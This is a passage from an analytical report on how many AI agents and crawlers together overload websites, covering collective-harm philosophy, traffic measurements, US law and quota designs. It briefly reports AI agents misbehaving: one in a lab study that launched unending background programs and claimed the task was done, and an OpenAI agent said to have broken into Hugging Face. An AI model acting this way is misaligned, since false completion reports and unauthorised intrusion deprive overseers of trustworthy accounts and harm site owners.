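### The harmless torturers

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem. Under one traditional test, a person is responsible for an outcome if they could have avoided it by acting differently. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, point out that when a group makes the decision, this test often leaves nobody responsible, which they call a "responsibility gap". The outage with 5,000 agents has this gap. Holding the whole group responsible is one way to close it, but an impact limit still has to specify what each agent should do.

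The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for anyone to feel. Together they cause agony, but each can say that no victim would notice if he stopped. Parfit thought that each torturer still acts wrongly, because a person can act wrongly by taking part in a set of acts that together cause harm, even if their own contribution seems negligible.

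Parfit also argued that harm can be real without being perceptible. One of his defences, described by Shrader-Frechette (1987), appeals to the total effect of an act. He argues that a torturer who adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims has done as much harm as one who tortures a single victim. Shrader-Frechette objects that Parfit treats pain as the model for all harm and assumes that comparisons such as "at least as bad as" are transitive.

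In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) accepts that some harms might be imperceptible but doubts that pain can be. In his version, one victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. If the victim can't feel the difference between 777 flipped switches and 778, it is hard to see how the 778th made the pain worse.

Kagan denies that such cases are possible. Suppose someone asks the victim "Are you in pain?" after each switch. With no switches on, the answer is no. If no switch made a difference that the victim could feel, the answer would never change, so it would still be no after 1,000 switches. But by then the victim is in agony, so at least one switch must have made a perceptible difference, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

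The philosopher Julia Nefsky, who calls this type of puzzle the Problem of Collective Harm, objected to Kagan's argument on the grounds that there may be no precise fact about where discomfort begins, just as no particular grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's side, arguing that either many acts make very small differences or a few make large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases. Howard Nye also thinks that an approach based on expected consequences can deal with vague harms.

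This dispute matters more on a real server that slows down gradually than for failed requests, which the archive can count. One agent might delay every page by a millisecond, which no reader would notice, while several thousand agents together make the site unpleasant to use. A designer who follows Parfit can add up the milliseconds, but one who counts only delays that people notice needs Kagan's argument, or some other reason to restrain each agent.

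### Expected harm

Kagan has a simpler answer for cases with a clear threshold. He imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. If shoppers buy 67 chickens in a day, no individual purchase makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered 50 anyway. If they buy exactly 50, every purchase makes a difference of 25 chickens. A shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of making that difference, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that the butcher orders one more.

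The same reasoning gives an agent at the archive a reason to hold back. An outage costs $10,000 and happens if more than 4,000 agents arrive. The agent makes the difference only if exactly 4,000 others come. Suppose it thinks that every number of others from 3,001 to 5,000 is equally likely. There are 2,000 possibilities, so its expected harm is

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \$10{,}000 = \$5$$

The agent should stay away if the visit is worth less than $5 to its user, and it can decide this without a central observer to divide the blame.

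Kagan also rejects giving each participant an equal share. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Each person's equal share is five lives, so any of them would seem justified in joining the group instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. But the fifth person added nothing and should have saved the other life. The Shapley value also gives each person five, and RECON's $2 charge in the outage case is based on a similar division.

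This is a good objection to using shares to decide what one agent should do when the others won't change their plans. It is a weaker objection to RECON, which can change many agents' plans together. The outage would still happen if only one agent left, but the $2 charge may persuade 1,000 to leave, which would prevent it.

### What known spare capacity does to the calculation

The $5 figure depends on the agent knowing very little. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know enough to make the chance of crossing a threshold far smaller than the figure assumes. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Anyone who knows his sales history knows that there is almost no chance of exactly 18,001 sales,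 so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Kagan's reasoning might instead suggest that a buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the 5,000 extra shirts, or one extra shirt on average.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers, including meat that shops order but don't sell. The buffers can be small, as long as people can rely on them. Kagan partly agrees, and says that someone who knew for certain that 66 other chickens would be sold could buy the 67th without doing harm. They disagree about how often people have such information.

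The archive could give agents information like this by publishing its traffic figures. Suppose the number of other agents each day follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200, so it is within 200 of the average on about two days in three.

| What the agent expects | Chance of exactly 4,000 others | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 3,001 to 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $5.00 |
| About 3,000 others | 1 in 135 million | Less than a hundredth of a cent |
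| About 3,600 others | 1 in 3,700 | $2.70 |
| About 4,000 others | 1 in 500 | $20 |
| About 5,000 others | 1 in 135 million | Less than a hundredth of a cent |

When the agent knows that the server usually has room for another 1,000 agents, its expected harm is close to zero, as Budolfson would predict. This is reasonable, because an outage is extremely unlikely. The last row is more troubling because an outage is almost certain with about 5,000 others on the way, yet the expected harm from one more agent is just as small. An agent that relied only on this calculation would hold back when the number of agents was near the threshold, but not when it was well past it.

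### Frequent and occasional users

Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, raises a different problem, which remains even if the estimates are right. She compares Ms. Lavish, who has a large heated home, flies often and drives a big car for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat, rarely travels and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure. The two drives then have the same expected harm and the same expected benefit, so a rule based on expected harm must allow both or forbid both. If it allows both, Lavish can go on driving every Sunday, and if it forbids both, Green acts wrongly by taking one of her rare trips.

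Agents at the archive can present the same choice. Suppose one user sends an agent there every day out of idle curiosity and another does so once a year, and each visit is worth $3 to its user. If the expected harm from each visit is $5, neither agent should ever go, but if it is $2.70, both may go at any time. The calculation for a single visit doesn't account for how often the user has sent an agent before.

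Nefsky concludes that a better account of these obligations has to be "imperfect". An imperfect duty, such as the duty to give to charity, leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is an allowance that covers many visits. A limit of ten visits a year would not affect occasional users, but daily users would have to choose which visits matter most.

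## Testing the limits against measured burdens from crawlers and agents

The archive's 5,000 agents are hypothetical, but automated traffic has overloaded the servers of many libraries, museums and software projects since 2024. Most of the evidence concerns crawlers that collect AI training data. Agents acting for users are harder to measure.

### Separating crawlers from agents

*FP-Agent* (2026) sorts AI traffic into four kinds. Training crawlers collect data for building models, and search crawlers build an index for AI search. Assistant fetchers retrieve a page when a user asks a question, and browsing agents operate a website step by step. The archive's agents could be either assistant fetchers or browsing agents.

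The best-known figures for automated traffic cover far more than crawlers and agents. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) compares two of these sources. The security company Imperva counted every request to its customers and reported that automated clients made 51% of them in 2024 and more than 53% in 2025. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, counted only requests for web pages and reported that 57.5% were automated in June 2026. Neither company's figures separate AI agents from other automated clients, and both companies sell protection against bots.

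Cloudflare also classifies AI crawlers by purpose. In July 2025, training accounted for 79% of their requests, search for 17%, and everything else, including fetching pages that users had asked for, for 4%. In a broader count in June 2026, training accounted for 52% and crawlers with mixed purposes for more than 36%. Google's crawler, for example, serves both its search engine and its AI products, so a site's owner can't tell which of them a request was for.

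Fetches that AI bots make on behalf of users grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to Cloudflare data cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Fastly, another network company that sells bot protection, which found that these fetches made up about a fifth of AI bot traffic by the middle of that year. Cloudflare's figures for the same summer imply a share of at most 4%, so the estimate depends heavily on which network is measured and which bots are included.

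*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes a test with no commercial interest behind it. The researchers left their websites open from January to May 2026 and recorded the uninvited visitors, which were mainly simple scraping programs, search and AI crawlers, and security scanners. But few users would have had reason to send an agent to a research site, so the result is weak evidence about agent traffic to shops or archives that people want to use.

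### How many requests one question causes

Chen and colleagues measured the load from individual questions between September and November 2026. They built two websites, put a secret code on each page and asked AI services questions that required the code. They then used the server logs to count the requests each question caused.

| Service | Requests for a working page (median) | Requests after a server error | Redirects followed in an endless loop |
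|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 to 8 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| xAI | 6 | 5 to 7 | 57 to 77 |

If every request from the archive's agents became six, about 667 agents, instead of 4,000, would use up the spare capacity. Retries also make an overload worse, because each failed request can produce several more. A server can send visitors an instruction to wait, called Retry-After, but none of the services waited and then retried as instructed.

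Some of this traffic is a side effect in the strict sense, because the task did not need it. When Chen and colleagues served a 2-megabyte page, xAI downloaded the whole page several times for an answer that used only the first 0.5 megabytes.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reduced the load on websites by using a page fetched for one customer to answer questions from others. OpenAI kept its copies for about 30 minutes, so thousands of questions about one page might cause only two fetches an hour. An archive whose readers all want different documents would gain little from shared copies. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to the load, and a penalty on each user's marginal effect would fall entirely on whoever asked first.

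### A crawler with a $5,000 bill

Read the Docs' *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) gives the clearest example of a crawler's financial cost. Read the Docs hosts documentation for open-source software. In May 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of compressed files from the site, including almost 10 terabytes in a single day, and the bandwidth cost over $5,000. A bug caused the crawler to download the same files hundreds of times each. The company behind the crawler later paid the bill.

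Read the Docs' setup contributed to the cost. An old redirect made the crawler bypass the cheap cached copies that the site would normally have served for such files. The crawler could count the bytes it downloaded but could not measure what each byte cost Read the Docs.

The next month, somebody used Facebook's content downloader to take another 10 terabytes. At May's rate of about $68 a terabyte, that would cost roughly $700. Read the Docs could not tell whether Meta or one of its users was responsible, and an email to the bot's contact address bounced. After Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its daily downloads fell from about 800 gigabytes to 200.

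### Wikimedia's missing spare capacity

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, can't trace its burden to one crawler. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report that the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

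The difference arises because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers. Bots also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from a core data centre. On these figures, a bot's page view produces about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. The true ratio may be lower, because the 35% probably leaves out some bots. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the foundation later found that some visitors it had counted as human were bots built to avoid detection.

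Wikimedia identified the bots behind the expensive traffic by noticing that most of it did not run JavaScript, the code browsers run to display many pages. This method can't separate training crawlers from fetches made for users. Chen and colleagues saw no sign that the OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI fetchers ran JavaScript either.

The burden of bot traffic became visible when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate, and network traffic doubled. A few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say the foundation could normally have absorbed such a surge, but bots were already using much of the capacity. The slowdown would be attributed to the people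 watching the video if the baseline were the previous day, but to the bots if it were a world without them.

A Wikipedia editor known as HaeB objected that Wikimedia shared the blame. It had offered no bulk download of its image collection for over a decade, so people who wanted the whole collection had to scrape it. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk or through Wikimedia's paid service. The foundation has a financial interest in the dispute because it sells that service, but the load gave it reason to complain anyway. In March 2026, *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) reported that automated requests were still causing an unsustainable load. About a third of the requests to Wikimedia's interfaces for software came from unidentified sources.

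### Swarms at libraries and museums

The GLAM-E Lab, which studies online cultural collections, surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums in April 2025. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* reports that 39 of the 43 responding institutions had seen traffic rise. Of those, 27 attributed the rise to bots and another seven thought bots might be contributing. Weinberg warns that institutions with problems were more likely to respond, and calls the attribution of traffic "more art than science". That spring, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories also surveyed sites that store research papers. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory reports that over 90% of the survey's 66 respondents had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week.

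Bots tend to arrive in bursts. On one server in the GLAM-E report, the processor was running below 25% of capacity when a swarm pushed it to 100%. Staff restarted the machine, but the load went straight back to 100%. Within about 40 minutes of the swarm's arrival, the bots had left and the load was normal. Another collection usually gets about 500 visits a day, but about once a month it gets around 10,000 in a day.

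Weinberg found the same kind of threshold as in the archive example. A rise in load from 20% to 40% of a site's capacity may affect nobody and cost nothing, while a further rise to 90% or 100% can take the site down. The bots in a swarm may come from hundreds of thousands of network addresses, and each bot often behaves well. One institution's site went down when search crawlers and AI crawlers arrived at the same time, and its staff didn't know how to divide the blame between them.

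The damage is usually temporary. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (2025) notes that servers can return to normal once a swarm moves on. That doesn't rule out a trespass claim, since the telephone subscribers in *Thrifty-Tel* also lost their lines only temporarily. One respondent in the GLAM-E survey estimated that its collection had an incident lasting about three minutes every day, which would add up to about 18 hours a year.

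Bots also burden institutions between outages. Almost all the respondents were spending more staff time on bots, and one company that hosts collections had raised its fees by 10%. The survey covered training crawlers, so none of these figures measures the burden from agents acting for users. A few institutions, however, had begun to notice searches that seemed to come from AI models answering someone's question.

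### Reports that people have to read

Machine-written messages can use up people's time even if they put little load on the server. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were AI-written junk. The project received about two reports a week, and each occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

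At that rate, about 20 junk reports a year would take between 30 and 240 hours of work. Only about 5% of all the reports described a real vulnerability, so most of the useless ones were apparently not AI junk. An agent that sends accurate reports is valuable, but the maintainers can't know the reports are accurate until they check them. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for security reports.

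Public bodies were receiving fake submissions in bulk before language models were common. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 internet rules were fake. One college student had generated about 7.7 million of them. Officials can group identical comments and read each text once, but they can't do this if an AI system words every complaint or information request differently.

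A few messages can also disable a machine. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher sent about ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments, after which the email server stopped working. In another test, an agent asked to keep watch on a file started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the job was done. The researchers were trying to cause failures, so the study doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

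### Four cases under four limits

The measurements suggest four cases for comparing the legal tests with the impact penalties. The first is real and the other three are invented. The total cost in each case is $20,000 a year.

1. **One heavy crawler.** It downloads 73 terabytes from Read the Docs, at a cost of just over $5,000.
2. **Ten moderate crawlers.** Ten companies each send the archive 5 requests a second, so 10 requests fail every second. The archive spends $20,000 on blocking and extra staff time.
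3. **Many users' agents.** The same traffic and the same cost come from 5,000 agents, each running in its user's own browser.
4. **A flood of reports.** Two hundred users' agents each send a software project one false bug report. Each report takes two hours to check, and the 400 hours are worth $50 each.

The single-agent penalty compares the world with and without one agent's activity. The joint penalty measures the total harm and divides it among those who caused it, as RECON does. Both penalties count failed requests and hosting bills. No court or experiment has decided any of these cases, so every verdict in the table comes from analysis.

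| Case | Trespass to chattels | CFAA minimum | Single-agent penalty | Joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy crawler | Possible | Met, but access was probably authorised | Works if tiny costs count | Works |
| Ten moderate crawlers | Possible | Not met: $2,000 each | Works for failed requests, but not for a full outage | Works if one monitor sees all ten |
| 5,000 users' agents | Doubtful | Not met: $4 each | Works for failed requests if tiny effects count, but not for a full outage | Works if one monitor sees them all |
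| 200 false reports | Fails | Not met: $100 each at most | Fails unless readers' time counts | Fails unless readers' time counts |

Read the Docs could prove that the heavy crawler increased its bandwidth bill. Intel lost to Hamidi partly because it had no evidence that his emails added to its running costs. But Read the Docs reported no outage, and a court might decide that a bandwidth charge alone is not impairment. The charge would probably count as loss under the CFAA. However, the files were public, and the judge in the Ryanair case held that anyone may visit public pages.

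A single-agent penalty should easily catch this crawler, since nobody else contributed to the bill, but rounding could still prevent it. Read the Docs gives the size of only one file, about 5.9 megabytes. If every file were that size, the crawler made some 12.4 million downloads at a cost of about four hundredths of a cent each. A designer who rounded the cost of each download to the nearest cent would record no cost at all. With only one contributor, the joint penalty is the same as a single-agent penalty on the whole month's downloads.

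**The ten moderate crawlers** cause a kind of harm that trespass law recognises. If one stopped crawling, failures would fall from 10 a second to 5, so the archive could show a measurable loss from any crawler it managed to identify. It would not need to predict imitators, as eBay did, because the other nine already exist. The CFAA is less useful because a court that split the cost evenly would attribute only $2,000 of loss to each company, below the statute's $5,000 minimum, and because the archive's pages are public.

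The single-agent penalty charges each crawler for 5 failures a second. This overcounts the harm, as it did with the 5,000 small agents, but gives every company a reason to send fewer requests. If the server instead crashes for everyone above 100 requests a second, the penalty is zero, because removing any one crawler would still leave 105. A joint penalty would give each crawler a tenth of the harm in both cases, but calculating it would require monitoring ten competing companies, and none has agreed to be monitored.

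**The 5,000 users' agents** together cause the same failures, but each one adds only one failed request every 100 seconds. To sue a user, the archive would first have to find them, and a jury would then have to decide whether that user's agent was a substantial factor in the archive's harm. The archive might prefer to sue the developer, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity leaves open a tort claim. Under the CFAA, a court following the same ruling would treat each user separately, with each responsible for a $4 loss.

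Chen and colleagues recorded requests that came from the AI services' own fetching systems, not from users' browsers, so a court could treat each company as a single actor and add up the loss caused by all its users' requests. The archive would still have to show that access to its public pages was unauthorised.

The two penalties produce the same pattern as they did for the ten crawlers, except that a designer might round each agent's marginal effect to zero. Ordinary rate limits don't help with agents this slow. Read the Docs asks automated visitors to stay under 4 requests a second, which is 400 times the rate of one of the archive's agents.

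The false reports fail the trespass test because, as in *Hamidi*, the time people spend reading messages is not an injury to the computer. The answer could change if the messages also stopped the mail server, as they did in the laboratory. The CFAA doesn't cover the reports either, because the project invites the public to send them. Even if a court counted all the reading time, the loss would be only $100 per sender.

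Neither penalty measures any harm if it counts only failed requests and hosting bills. The single-agent penalty works very well once the designer includes the time volunteers spend checking reports. Each report takes two hours to check regardless of how many others arrive, so 200 separate penalties add up to exactly 400 hours. A joint penalty becomes useful only if the volunteers run out of time and genuine reports have to wait.

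### Why each limit fails

The bug reports fall outside trespass to chattels because of the kind of harm they cause, and neither sending more of them nor learning every sender's name would change that. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) proposes using negligence, the tort of failing to take reasonable care, for intangible harms that trespass to chattels does not cover. The proposal concerns scraping, and a court would still have to decide that a bot's operator owed the other side a duty of care. The designer of an impact penalty can simply add a variable for readers' time, though the agent would then need an estimate of how long its report takes to check.

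*Size* explains the CFAA results for the crawlers and users' agents at the archive, apart from the problem of authorisation. If one company ran all ten crawlers, it would have caused a loss of $20,000, which is above the minimum. Knowing every user's name would not help in the third case, because each user would still account for only $4. Size also causes the rounding problem in the single-agent penalty, which a designer can fix by keeping a running total.

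A running total does not address a full outage. To address one, the designer has to change the comparison, for instance by calculating a joint penalty.

The main obstacle to trespass claims against the moderate crawlers is not knowing who caused the harm. It was also the first obstacle for Read the Docs, which could not identify who had downloaded 10 terabytes. Even a site that can name the operator may not sue. Pattison and colleagues note that trespass suits over automated traffic are rare because the owner has to prove harm. Few of the institutions in the GLAM-E survey thought the law would solve their problem, and Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) says lawsuits are impractical for open-source projects.

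The joint penalty depends on this information most of all, because nobody can divide a total that hasn't been measured. A developer could at least count the requests from its own agents, but even that may take some work. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that big companies don't always know how much traffic they send, and that several teams in one company may download the same data.

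## Writing a limit that covers the total

Even if each of the archive's 5,000 agents obeyed a strict limit on its own traffic, together they could still overload the server. To prevent that, someone has to cap their total requests and keep count. US environmental law has dealt with a similar problem in wetlands and rivers since the 1970s. Its rules are a better starting point than the trespass cases because regulators can limit the total before the damage happens.

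### Permits for many small projects

Putting soil, rock or other fill into US waters usually requires a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. Reviewing every small project separately would take a long time, so subsection (e) allows general permits for whole categories of similar activities. The U.S. Code's *Permits for dredged or fill material* requires that the activities in a category cause only minimal environmental harm "when performed separately" and that their cumulative effect also be minimal. A general permit lasts at most five years, and the government can change or revoke it sooner if the activities prove harmful.

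Suppose a thousand landowners each fill a tenth of an acre to build a road across a stream. Each crossing would easily pass the first test, but together they would fill 100 acres. If they were all in a watershed with 2,000 acres of wetland, 5% of the wetland would be gone.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) put 57 permits into force in March 2026. It defines the cumulative effect as the combined effect of everything done under one permit, in one region, while the permit lasts. This definition counts strangers' projects together, whether or not they cooperated and whether or not any one project made a difference. However, it doesn't combine projects under different permits. An archive that copied the definition might set separate limits for crawlers and agents, and the two groups could together overload its server even if each stayed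 within its limit.

The Corps' engineers choose the region, which can be a lake, a watershed, a county or a whole state. Their choice can decide the result. The same 100 acres would be only 0.01% of the wetland in a state with a million acres of it. A developer of AI agents could similarly make its load look small by averaging it over every website its agents visit.

Before issuing a general permit, officials must also forecast how often people will use it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General permits* requires a published estimate of the number of discharges until the permit expires, including repeated discharges in one place. The forecast partly serves the same purpose as predicted imitation, but it applies to everyone in the category, so no single defendant is held responsible for what others might do.

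The forecast can still be wrong. Some of the permits let people start work without telling the Corps, so it may not know how many projects there are. In 2015 the Corps corrected errors in its forecast for surface coal mining, which raised the figures, but it still judged the total effect to be minimal. The law attaches no number to "minimal", and critics think officials apply the word too broadly. The environmental group NRDC objects in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* that a single general permit could cover oil and gas pipelines that cross hundreds of water bodies.

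General permits give people a reason to keep their projects small. In fiscal year 2024, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notification under a nationwide permit and 253 days to process a standard individual permit. An archive could offer agents a similar incentive by promising not to block those that stay within a published limit.

### Dividing up a river's capacity

General permits cap a total but don't say how much of it each person can use. For rivers and lakes that are already too polluted, the Clean Water Act requires states to go further and calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most of a given pollutant that the water can take while still meeting its quality standard. A state estimates this capacity, measures what all the sources now discharge, works out how much they must cut, and gives each source or group of sources a share. The Environmental Protection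 Agency (EPA) approves the plan or replaces it. The EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* expresses the total as

$$\text{TMDL} = \sum \text{WLA} + \sum \text{LA} + \text{MOS}$$

WLA, a wasteload allocation, is the share allotted to a source that needs a discharge permit, such as a sewage works. LA, a load allocation, covers all other sources, including natural ones. MOS is a margin of safety, included because nobody can predict exactly how the water will respond.

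If the archive can handle 100 requests a second, it could divide them in the same way, with 30 for agents, 60 for people and 10 as a margin of safety. The plan must also allow for seasonal changes in the water. Similarly, an archive with many student readers would need a lower limit for agents before exams.

Enforcement is weaker for pollution from scattered sources, such as fertiliser washing off fields. A factory's share of the pollution limit becomes a condition of its permit, but according to the EPA, programmes for scattered sources may rely on subsidies or voluntary action. If those sources don't cut their pollution, the river can fail its standard even though every factory complies. A crawler with a known operator is like the factory, while agents in thousands of users' own browsers are more like the fields.

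### What a website can count

A website has four main ways to manage automated visitors.

| Tool | What it counts | Who sets the terms | Why visitors comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Nothing | The site | They choose to |
| Rate limit | Requests from each address or account, or from a whole group | The site | The server refuses the excess |
| Charge per crawl | Paid requests | The site, perhaps through a marketplace | They can't get the page without paying |
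| Signed identity | Requests from each developer or agent | Developers sign, and the site decides what to allow | They may get better access |

The oldest is robots.txt, which Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. It became a formal internet standard in 2022, but Chang and He note that compliance is voluntary and that smaller or malicious bots often ignore it. Pattison and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most scrapers still respected the file, although early AI agents such as PerplexityBot had disregarded it. Agents also can't learn from the file that the server is full.

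Chang and He argue that the file could nevertheless create a contract. On their view, someone who sends a program to read the file and then take the site's content accepts the site's terms, much as a driver accepts a car park's terms by putting money in the machine. If courts agreed, a site could sue for breach of contract without showing that the program had impaired its server.

A rate limit can restrict either one visitor or a whole group. In a common design, the server adds tokens to a supply at a steady pace and removes one for each request. When the tokens run out, it refuses further requests. If all agents drew on one supply of 30 tokens a second, the archive would cap their total. But a single fast crawler could use up the supply, so the archive would also need a limit for each user. Visitors can evade a rate limit by changing addresses, and a refusal doesn't always make them slow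 down, as Chen and colleagues' tests showed.

A charge reduces traffic without a fixed quota, if the price is right. Suppose the value of each request to users is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 cents. A charge of 0.04 cents would deter the least valuable 40% of requests and reduce the agents' traffic from 50 a second to 30. But if the values ranged up to 0.2 cents, the same charge would leave 40 a second, and the server would be full. A charge also favours a company over a student who needs the page just as much. Pattison and colleagues see promise in small payments because agents could decide whether a page is worth the fee, which takes people too much time. They mention TollBit, RedPine and RSL as marketplaces that could handle licences for many publishers at once.

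With a signed identity, a developer uses a secret key to sign each of its agents' requests, and the site checks the signature with a matching public key. The archive could then add up each developer's traffic, even if it came from thousands of home computers. Pattison and colleagues think existing login and credential standards could support this, but they want legislation to establish common standards. Some developers have been reluctant to identify their agents, as Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta showed.

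Without signatures, tracing an agent takes cooperation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split. A site's operator sees an agent's requests but not the account behind them. The company hosting the agent's language model has logs linked to that account but doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. Nobody had identified the source until the two investigations were combined.

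The proposed solution is to put a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, on a page that the agent will read. An authorised body then asks the model's host to search for the code in its logs from around the time of the visit. When the operator was not trying to hide, this identified the account almost every time. It could show the archive's owner that one person was behind a hundred agents, if those agents used a hosted model. But each search covers a short period and needs the host's help, so the method is better for investigating a suspicious visitor than for keeping a running total.

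### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires them to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. Users cannot override this rule. The archive's other readers are non-users, so the rule covers them in principle, but most of its examples concern the user's own money, files and data. The examples include web requests that contain sensitive information, but not the load that requests place on a server.

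The document also requires the model and the user to agree on the scope of a task. The scope always includes a time when the agent must stop, and it can include a maximum cost. In one example, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget for a business trip. Any sub-agents must work under the same scope, but it is unclear whether four of them could spend $4,000 each or would have to share it. Limiting the total would require one running count of spending across all of them.

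OpenAI does ask its models to consider what would happen if many copies made the same choice, but in a passage about free expression. It says a model should not avoid topics in a way that, if "repeated at scale", could shut some viewpoints out of public life. An agent could apply the same reasoning to the archive by asking whether the server could handle the same request from every copy. It could handle requests from 3,000 copies but not from 5,000, so the agent would need to know how many copies there were and how much capacity was free.

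These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report an update in August 2026, but the main changes they list concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* again says that agents should control real-world side effects when they fill in details a user left out.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also treats permanent harm as especially serious, saying that humanity must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes" in the transition to advanced AI. An overloaded server recovers when traffic falls, so a rule focused on irreversible harm would give the archive's outages a low priority, even if they happened every day.

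### Who should hold the budget

The agent, its user, its developer and the website could each keep the count, but each would miss something.

| Holder | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own requests | Other agents' requests |
| User | All the agents they run, from any developer | Other users' agents |
| Developer | Requests from every copy of its software | Other developers' agents |
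| Website | All the requests it receives | Which agents belong to the same user |

Only the website's operator can see the whole load on its server, so the operator is best placed to set the total. The operator can also enforce a limit if agents use the site's API, an interface that lets programs request data or actions directly. Desai and Riedl see APIs as a way to restrict an agent's authority and stop it from misbehaving. The archive could give each user an API key with a quota, but an agent using an ordinary browser would bypass it.

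Developers are better placed to divide the total among users, because they know which accounts run which agents. But a developer has a commercial reason to favour its paying customers over a distant library. Kolt and colleagues also complain that the way developers choose the principles in their behaviour documents is often opaque and lacks public scrutiny. If developers kept the count, the archive would need to check it, which it could do by comparing their figures with the signed requests in its own logs.

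### When a site can turn agents away

A website that sets the total could set it at zero. Pattison and colleagues would prevent this with three principles. *Delegation* means people who are entitled to use a service can normally send an agent, just as they can choose their browser. *Transparency* requires sites to say what they block and why, and agents to say whom they act for. If a person could have visited anonymously, the agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it. *Proportional restriction* means a site can limit agents only when the limit addresses a concrete risk.

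A restriction must suit its aim, be the mildest measure that can achieve it, and do no more harm than good. Legitimate aims include limiting server load, preventing fraud and protecting other people's privacy. Protecting a site's competitive position is not a legitimate aim, and preventing lost advertising revenue may not be either.

At the archive, a ban on all agents would fail the second test, because the server has room for thousands of them. A cap on their total would probably pass. The archive wouldn't have to show that any one agent had done damage, because Pattison and colleagues define a concrete risk by evidence about a class of agents. That evidence can come from tests or past incidents. Their standard is therefore much easier to apply to an aggregate burden than the rule in *Hamidi*.

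Sites have arguments for a broader power to refuse. They pay for the servers, and US law doesn't generally require a company to help its rivals. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer's antitrust suit over Verizon's alleged failure to share its network with competitors. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If sites have to admit agents, companies that collect training data may pretend to be acting for users.

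Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law, so existing precedent doesn't settle the matter. They point out that the law already lets people use screen readers and ad blockers, which also come between a site and its visitors. Under their proposal, sites could still block programs that don't identify themselves, and could restrict agents whose costs or volume caused real harm. For example, the proposal would allow Wikipedia volunteers to ban TomWikiAssist, as they did in March 2026 after the AI agent began editing and creating pages. One such agent may be no great problem, but hundreds could overwhelm the people who review changes.

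The proposal suits large platforms better than small archives. Amazon can study its agent traffic and design a narrow restriction. A library with one technician can block all agents in an afternoon but may not be able to run a system of quotas. Unless quota software becomes as easy to use as a block, a complete ban may be the "least restrictive" measure a small site can manage, at least while its server is overloaded.

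### A limit for the archive

If the archive keeps 10 of its 40 spare requests a second in reserve, 5,000 agents can share the other 30, which gives each of them

$$\frac{100 - 60 - 10}{5{,}000} = 0.006$$

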